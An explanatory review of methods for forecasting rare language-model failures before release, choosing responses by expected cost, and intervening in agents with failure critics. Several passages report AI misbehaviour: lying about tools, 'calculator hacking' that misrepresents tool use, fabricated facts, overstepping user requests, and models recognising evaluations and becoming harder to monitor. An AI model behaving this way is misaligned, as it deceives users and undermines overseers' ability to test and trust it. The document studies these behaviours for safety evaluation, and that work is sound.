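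Because ReAP uses only camera images and planned movements, it can monitor a policy other than the one it trained on. After training and calibration on OpenVLA's runs, it scored 0.75 on π₀, compared with 0.78 when it trained on π₀. It did much worse on new tasks. With three of ten tasks held out, ReAP scored 0.57 and SAFE-LSTM 0.56. The difference is well within the variation between repetitions, and neither score is far above the 0.5 for never raising an alarm. The scores were this low even though Liu and colleagues had calibrated the thresholds on runs of the new tasks, an advantage that VLA-TuG did not have in its tests.

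## Forecasting rare failures before a model is released

Before releasing a language model, a developer needs to estimate how often the model will fail across everything people will use it for, including failures too rare to turn up in a test. Robot monitors like VLA-TuG and ReAP instead assess one run at a time.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses. In a test of 3,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers is 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. If people then use the model 10 million times, they will get about 100 dangerous answers.

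A test with no failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The developer needs 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 4.7/n. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and showing that a rate is at most that low would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

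The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the grader catches every failure. Running the same few prompts many times doesn't meet the first condition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts, then forecast incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. If a model had no failures in such a test, the bound would be 1 in 3,000 for prompts drawn at random from those 90, but the test would provide little evidence about other prompts.

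### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 997 times out of 1,000 and gives a harmful answer the other three times, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%. A single trial would almost certainly show a refusal, and the prompt would look as safe as one that never produces a harmful answer.

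A developer can then ask how fast the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but a release might involve 100,000 prompts, so Q(100,000) has to come from extrapolation. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
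2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
3. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its own fitted line.)

Converted back into probabilities, the forecast is

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so k is positive and Q(n) rises towards 1 as n grows.

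For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Two points are enough to determine the line in this example, and base-10 logarithms make the pattern easier to see.

| One prompt in | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
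| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the middle column by three quarters. Extrapolating the tenfold growth in probability would have given a forecast of 10% for the last row. Even 2.1% is serious, because a user who submits that prompt 50 times has about a 65% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They suggest that later work test the fit for each forecast.

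The same curve also gives a forecast of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when each of n prompts runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit one. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is about 63%.

### How far off the forecasts were

For the main tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they extended the forecasts to as many as 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same set. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all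 the test prompts, including the harmless majority.

The paper gives errors as average differences in base-10 logarithms. The table converts these into factors, so 10× means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47× | 235× |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 6× | 4,500× |
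| Aggregate risk | 19× | 330× |

Using only the riskiest prompts is clearly better, but a typical error of 47× is large. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The probabilities were tiny, though, and the absolute errors were all below 0.02. They were tiny because the researchers mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model to compute.

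A more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, although the extrapolation reached only 10,000 prompts. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a prompt in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. In the main test, the tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, while the log-normal method did so 72% of the time.

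The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a billion queries is a million times as many as a test of 1,000 prompts, and the line still depends on ten prompts, so a few unusual ones in the test set could change the forecast a great deal.

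### Making rare failures cheaper to sample

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by altering a model's activations to make a less safe version. They sample answers from the less safe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each of those has a weight of 1/10,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Measuring that rate directly would take hundreds of thousands of answers from the original model.

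Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, partly reverse the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities until failures are common enough to count, then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 and needed about 1,000 graded answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the model being tested and keep shifting effort to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in a failure.

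These methods measure a failure rate on a given set of prompts with less compute, but none of them tests whether those prompts resemble what users will send.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI takes its test prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a December 2025 OpenAI post about production evaluations and takes its categories of misaligned behaviour from that post. The researchers start with de-identified ChatGPT conversations from the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of responses with a given misbehaviour, and the researchers check its accuracy by running the same graders on real traffic after release.

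The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates after release, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
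| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5× over several releases. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search, was much less accurate. The simulation predicted a large fall in the rate, but the rate more than tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

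OpenAI's usual alternative was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI explains in its August update on GPT-5.6 that it built this kind of test around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, so the scores are not rates of failure in normal use. The scores also poorly predicted whether a problem would grow. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

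The simulation had more difficulty beating a no-change forecast, which assumes the previous model's rates will hold. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average by the researchers' main statistical measure. Williams and colleagues point out that it won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't identify those categories before release, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast looks bad. The simulation is useful as an early warning of large changes. When a misbehaviour stays about as common as before, the old rate is a good forecast and requires no simulation.

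OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the team registered only some of them before the release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, the researchers corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse against the alternatives.

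To find out where the errors came from, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates apart from sampling noise. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects its response-generation software differed from the live version, and has since fixed this.

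### Users who don't resemble the test prompts

All these forecasts assume that future prompts will be like past ones. The 2.5× figure suggests that ordinary changes between two similar models make the forecasts only somewhat less accurate, but a new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Neither the replayed conversations nor the observed rates included business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), access through the programming interface, or conversations with attached files, so comparing the forecasts with the observed rates doesn't test them on those uses.

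In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested forecasts based on older, less suitable prompts by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private data. That is a good result for auditors without access to a company's logs. But for six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

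### People who look for failures

The average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor predictor of how often a user who is trying to cause a failure will succeed. Even if a harmful answer comes up only once in 100,000 ordinary uses, an attacker who finds a prompt that produces it 2% of the time will need about 50 attempts on average. If the attacker publishes the prompt and other people start using it, the average rate changes too, and the old estimate no longer applies.

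The forecast of the highest elicitation probability is more relevant here because it covers the best prompt an attacker could find among n. But Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the test and don't learn from the model's replies. A real attacker can adjust each attempt based on the last, so the forecast is likely to be too low. Developers can also search for failures with an optimiser. As the paper notes, this may find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

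### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, any forecast from that test will be too optimistic. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 99–100% of those from OpenAI's conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues that a conversation is a test, at least for that model.

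This problem has become more pressing with newer models. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, doubted what its own tests of Astra could show. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. This also affects the graders, because they read the model's written reasoning to judge its intent when grading misaligned behaviour. If the reasoning leaves out the intent, the graders may record fewer failures both before and after release. The forecast and the observed rate would then agree, but both would be too low.

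### Tasks longer than one response

The ChatGPT simulation generates a single response, but an agent may take hundreds of actions. If each action had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, a task with 200 actions would fail about once in 500 attempts. Real actions aren't independent, and a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a harmful result. In an account of its long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model after incidents of this general kind, and concludes that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content.

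Testing agents also requires an environment that responds to their actions. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 internal Codex tasks. At first, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the imitating model was given access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the real and simulated runs were indistinguishable.

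This is encouraging, but a realistic-looking run doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate, and tasks with no earlier counterpart can't be replayed. OpenAI has since run more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in simulation with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison ranks the two models on past tasks but doesn't measure the failure rate on the longer tasks that people may give a stronger model.

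### What a release decision can rest on

Forecasts are most useful for finding behaviours that are about to become more common while the developer can still address them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond users' requests in coding tasks, although the rates were low. A developer can respond to such a warning with more training or monitoring, even without knowing the exact rate.

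Using a forecast to decide whether a model passes is riskier. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 20 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4's forecast of 1.7 would have passed, even with a fivefold safety margin, but the real rate was 35.2. A 21-fold margin, the size of the worst error, would require a forecast below about 1 per 100,000. That is close to the lowest rate OpenAI believes the simulation can measure, 0.5 per 100,000 messages.

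A forecast can also help decide how widely to release a model at first. If the failure rate is probably no more than 1 in 100,000 and the developer can accept ten failures, it can start with about a million uses. If those produce no failures, and monitoring would have caught any, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in a million and a wider release is easier to justify. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release and forecasting how much longer the risk will stay low.

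Simulation only works for failures that the developer can tolerate a few times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For harms like that, OpenAI treats simulation as an addition to deliberate attacks on the model and targeted tests of extreme risks, and a simulation that finds no failures is not a good reason to skip either.

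## Choosing a response by its expected cost

Forecasts and alarms both leave an operator with an estimate of risk and a decision to make. Decision theory has a standard rule for such decisions. The operator lists the available responses, works out what each would cost under each possible outcome, weights those costs by the probabilities of the outcomes, and takes the response with the lowest total:

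expected cost of response a = Σ P(outcome) × C(a, outcome)

Here C(a, outcome) is the cost of choosing a under that outcome. Costs can be measured in money, computing time or anything else, as long as they all use the same unit. Any alarm threshold already implies a cost for a wrong answer, though choosing that number explicitly may feel arbitrary. For example, someone who recomputes every answer with a risk above 5% and accepts the rest is treating an error as 20 times as costly as a recomputation.

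### Accept or reject

With only two responses, the rule becomes a threshold. Accepting an answer costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected cost is pL, where p is the risk of an error. Rejecting the answer and using a fallback costs R in either case. Rejection is cheaper when

pL > R, or p > R/L

C. K. Chow published the reject rule in 1970. In its usual form, an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of c, so a classifier should give its most probable label only if that label's probability is above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of labels and lets c vary from case to case, which suits a fallback that takes longer on some inputs than on others.

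For two labels and a rejection cost of c = 0.2, the classifier predicts "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 80%, predicts "negative" if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The score therefore has to be accurate only near the thresholds. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the cost of rejection should be below 0.5, because a random guess between two labels costs 0.5 on average.

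Chow also worked out how many errors each extra rejection removes. On a plot of errors against rejections, the slope of the curve equals the rejection threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses this result to show that each further rejection removes fewer errors. Rejecting the next 100 answers removes about 20 errors when the threshold is 20%, but only about two once it has fallen to 2%.

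The same reasoning works when the model predicts a quantity. If the harm from an error grows with the square of the error, the operator multiplies the expected squared error by the cost per unit of squared error and compares the result with the cost of the fallback. A direct error predictor such as DEUP can estimate the expected squared error.

### Adding a cheap check

Suppose a surrogate model gives an answer, and an undetected error costs 20. The three possible responses are to accept the answer, to run an exact computation that costs 1 and is always right, or to run a second check that costs 0.2 and catches 70% of errors. Correcting a caught error costs nothing more.

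The check misses 30% of errors, so the expected cost of running it is 0.2 + 0.3 × 20p, or 0.2 + 6p.

| Response | Expected cost at risk p | Cheapest when the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20p | below about 1.4% |
| Check | 0.2 + 6p | between about 1.4% and 13.3% |
| Compute exactly | 1 | above about 13.3% |

Two responses cost the same at each boundary. Accepting costs the same as checking when 20p = 0.2 + 6p, so p = 0.2/14, or about 1.4%. Checking costs the same as computing exactly when 0.2 + 6p = 1, so p = 0.8/6, or about 13.3%. Without the check, the only threshold would be Chow's, at 1/20, or 5%. At that risk, accepting and computing exactly each cost 1, while checking costs 0.5.

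With the same 70% catch rate, a check that cost more than 0.7 would not be the best choice at any level of risk. If each caught error then needed an exact computation, the boundaries would move slightly, to about 1.5% and 11.9%.

### When the score is wrong

Suppose the risk score in this example is always one fifth of the true risk. The ranking stays the same, but the operator now sometimes picks the wrong response.

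| True risk | Stated risk | Response chosen | Expected cost | Cost of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Accept | 1.0 | 0.5 (check) |
| 10% | 2% | Check | 0.8 | 0.8 (check) |
| 40% | 8% | Check | 2.6 | 1.0 (compute exactly) |

In the middle row, the score is just as wrong as in the others, but it does no damage because both figures fall in the same band. A score that is too high can cause a loss of at most 1 per case, from an unnecessary exact computation, while a score that is too low can cause a loss of up to 19, if the operator accepts an answer that is certain to be wrong.

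Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found his rule does badly when the estimates contain large errors, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* also warns against using Chow's rule on scores estimated from data, and describes a method that sets the threshold from the measured trade-off between detections and false alarms.

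In the three-response example, an operator with enough labelled past cases could try many pairs of thresholds, add up what each pair would have cost on those cases, and keep the pair with the lowest total. This works even with an uncalibrated score like PAGER's, as long as the score ranks the cases well.

### More than one kind of failure

The expected-cost rule needs a separate probability for each outcome with a different cost, because a single probability of failure may hide the probability that matters most. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and dropping it costs 2 while hitting a person costs 500. The robot can continue, grip harder or stop. Gripping harder costs 0.05 and prevents 80% of drops but no collisions, and stopping costs 1.

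| Run | Chance of a drop | Chance of a collision | Carry on | Grip harder | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1 |
| B | 9.5% | 0.5% | 2.69 | 2.59 | 1 |

Both runs have a 10% chance of failure, but the robot should grip harder in run A and stop in run B. If the total risk stays at 10%, stopping becomes the best response once the chance of a collision passes about 0.18%. Few monitors could estimate such a small probability reliably, and VLA-TuG's weak performance at predicting the type of failure on unfamiliar tasks suggests that it couldn't. When one outcome is far worse than the rest, it may be safer to assume a minimum probability for it than to rely on the predictor's estimate.

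### Handing over to a person who also makes mistakes

So far the fallback has always been right. A person isn't, so the operator has to compare two error rates. If the system is wrong with probability p, the person with probability e, and the person's time costs t, handing over is worthwhile when

L(p − e) > t

Suppose L = 20 and t = 1, and the system has a 30% chance of error on a blurred photograph while the person has a 28% chance. Handing it over would reduce the expected cost of errors by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 but cost 1, so the system should keep it. On a clearer photograph of something unusual, the system might have a 10% chance of error and the person 1%. Handing that one over would reduce the expected cost of errors by 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the system should hand it over. A threshold on p alone, set between 10% and 30%, would reverse both decisions.

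Learning to defer means training a system on past cases to choose between answering and handing the case to a person. The training data have to include the person's answers as well as the system's. If people have answered only the cases that were hard for the system, their accuracy on the rest is unknown.

When there are more worthwhile cases than a person has time to review, the operator should rank them by net saving per minute. With ten minutes left, two five-minute cases that save 2 each are better than one ten-minute case that saves 3. This is equivalent to raising t, the value placed on the person's time, until the remaining cases fit into the working day. A live monitor can't wait to see the whole day's cases, so its operator has to set t in advance. If the queue makes people hurry, e rises and every handover becomes less useful. False alarms take up the same hours, so a monitor whose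 alarms are rarely correct can make the person worse at handling the real ones.

### When the response itself does harm

These examples all assume that a response can waste time or money but can't turn a success into a failure. That assumption is often wrong for a language-model agent in the middle of a task, because warning the agent or undoing one of its actions can change everything it does next.

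Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when the benefits exceed the harm. The paper is a February 2026 preprint from Writer, an AI company. It compares two runs of the same task, one with interventions and one without, and defines three quantities:

- p is the failure rate without interventions.
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with interventions.
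- The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that become failures with interventions.

Out of all tasks, interventions rescue a share p × r and spoil a share (1 − p) × d. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr + pd > d, so interventions help only if

p > d/(r + d)

If the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d are equal, interventions are worthwhile only when the agent fails more than half the time. If d is three times r, the agent has to fail more than 75% of the time.

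The condition leaves out the cost of the interventions. If they cost k per task and a failure costs L, the expected-cost rule raises the threshold for intervening to p > (d + k/L)/(r + d).

### The pilot on ALFWorld

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before switching interventions on. They tried this with Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. The agent failed on about 89% of the tasks, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold is therefore

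0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

Since 89% is above 82%, interventions should help. The expected gain is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points, which is also the gain the paper reports for the pilot. The two figures have to match because the three rates come from the same tasks as the reported gain, so the match isn't evidence for the theory. The test is whether the rates hold for other tasks.

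Undoing the agent's last action, the kind of intervention that produced the pilot's gain, also helped on the full set of 202 tasks, but by less than the pilot's rates implied. The agent failed 94.2% of the time on the full set. Combined with the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, that predicts a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gain was only 1.1 to 2.1 points.

A pilot this small can't give much better estimates. The percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. If those are the counts, the disruption rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, 25 changed outcomes would still split at least as unevenly as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. When an agent rarely succeeds, even 100 tasks contain few successes for estimating d.

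### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The main experiment used a critic, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. It was trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs and had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks kept out of training. When the critic put the risk above 60%, the system intervened with either a rollback, which undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or a warning, which left the action in place and told the agent that the critic predicted failure. The agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

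The researchers tested three agents on ALFWorld, HotPotQA and GAIA. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA questions require web searches and other tools. Each agent ran in four versions, which combined either rollbacks or warnings with either the critic's raw scores or its recalibrated scores.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interventions | Success with interventions (four versions) |
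|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

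Interventions did not raise the success rate of any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to about 38% even with rollbacks, the less harmful type of intervention. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with warnings.

The losses are much more certain than the gain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.014 for the 2.8-point gain, but four versions of the intervention were tested on Qwen in ALFWorld. The paper's correction for multiple tests would multiply the smallest p-value by four, which gives 0.056 if 0.014 is the uncorrected figure. Vasudev and colleagues call the gain directional evidence.

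An intervention can make an agent fail a task it was about to get right. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, the correct answer, but the critic intervened. The agent then started a search, which triggered another intervention, and it ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax's share of HotPotQA tasks without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, so much of its fall in performance came from running out of steps. The paper traces every disruption it analysed to an intervention in the agent's first two steps, on a task the agent would otherwise have solved immediately.

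Interventions sometimes worked as intended. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first chose Carter. After three interventions, it did some research and correctly changed its answer to Seals.

### Was the prediction really accurate?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the critic is secondary and that the main problem is how agents react to corrections. But they measured r and d for the critic and the response together, so both rates depend partly on the quality of the predictions:

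- r = (share of failures that trigger an intervention) × (share of those that the intervention rescues)
- d = (share of successes that trigger an intervention) × (share of those that the intervention spoils)

A critic that never raised a false alarm would have a disruption rate, d, of zero. The threshold d/(r + d) would then also be zero, so even a weak intervention would help a little.

The critic raised many false alarms. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed on 42 without interventions. With the critic running, 78 tasks received three or more interventions. At least 36 of those were among the 58 tasks that Qwen had solved on its own, which is a false-alarm rate of at least 62%. The interventions recovered 7 of the 42 failed tasks (r = 17%) and disrupted 11 of the 58 solved ones (d = 19%), which puts the threshold at 53%. The failure rate of 42% was below that threshold, so the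 interventions did more harm than good.

Poor calibration partly explains how a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can do this. A critic can rank cases well and still give them scores above the 60% threshold. Recalibration cut the number of interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM-4.7, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. Even after recalibration, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13–15 percentage points on average.

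The critic's AUROC also pools steps from different tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task. On 80,036 real runs, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945, slightly better than Writer's critic, without using any information from the run it was scoring.

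One test by Vasudev and colleagues suggests that the critic provided little useful information once a run was under way, though they did not compare good and bad runs of the same task. Qwen solved 49% of the HotPotQA tasks when interventions came at random steps, as often as the critic would have made them. It solved 51% when the critic chose the steps at the usual threshold, 54% at the best threshold, and 57% with no interventions. If the critic had been good at picking out failing runs, its interventions should have done far better than random ones.

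### How much perfect prediction would add

The paper also estimates a ceiling by counting the benefit of interventions only on tasks that fail without them. The table compares this ceiling with the actual results for rollbacks on HotPotQA, using recalibrated scores. The last column shows a second ceiling, where the agent does each task twice and a perfect judge picks the better run.

| Agent | No intervention | Actual critic | Perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
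|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

For MiniMax, perfect prediction would turn a loss of 25.5 points into a gain of 4, so prediction matters a lot there. The figures imply that rollbacks rescued about 4 tasks in 100 and spoiled about 30 that would have succeeded. That makes r about 11%, d about 46% and the threshold about 81%, far above MiniMax's 36% failure rate.

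But the paper is right that, with these responses, better prediction can help only a little. Even with perfect prediction, rollbacks would rescue only 11–18% of the failures, so the response needs to improve too.

Choosing the better of two runs has a higher maximum gain, 6.7 to 11 points, because it leaves both runs undisturbed. However, it takes twice the computation, and a real judge makes mistakes. When Vasudev and colleagues had the critic choose between a successful and a failed run, it chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Choosing between runs also isn't possible for tasks the agent can do only once, such as sending an email.

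A further problem with r and d is that they can include outcomes that changed by chance, as the last column suggests. If two ordinary Qwen runs each solve 57% of the tasks and together solve 68%, then both solve the same 46%, and each solves 11% that the other doesn't. Repeating 100 tasks with no critic would then look like 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions, compared with the 7 and 11 that the paper counted with interventions. Another of the paper's analyses suggests that two runs disagree less often than this, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A pilot should include a second run without interventions, to show how many outcomes change by chance.

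The paper's summary table of recoveries and disruptions can't settle the question because it contradicts the success rates. It lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean a large gain, but GLM did no better with interventions on either benchmark. The table may count individual interventions instead of tasks.

The results also come from one small critic and two deliberately simple interventions. The researchers trained larger critics, with 14 billion parameters, but did not test them in live interventions. These had lower AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.93, probably because the training data covered so few tasks.

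### Predicting whether help will help

Two agents that are equally likely to fail can need different treatment. A hint could help an agent that keeps searching the same drawer, but not one that lacks a tool it needs. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a controller trained to predict how much an intervention would improve the result, instead of how likely the agent was to fail. With the same inputs and type of model, this change reduced the average shortfall relative to the best possible choice from 0.51 to 0.09 on ALFWorld. On 300 new tasks, where the intervention was to hand over to a stronger model, the controller handed over less often than a failure-based trigger (35% of the time against 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

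*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) cites the Writer paper and provides much more detailed evidence. The researchers took 1,864 runs by two agents, went back to every step except the last, intervened in four different ways, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. A classifier using the agents' uncertainty detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but the measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step where an intervention would work. Judges usually placed an agent's first error in the last third of the run, while interventions were most useful in the middle.

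VoS (Value of Steering) is a monitor trained on the measured effects of intervening. It intervenes at the step where the predicted gain is largest, if that gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set much as in max-conformal calibration, so that VoS should disturb no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%.

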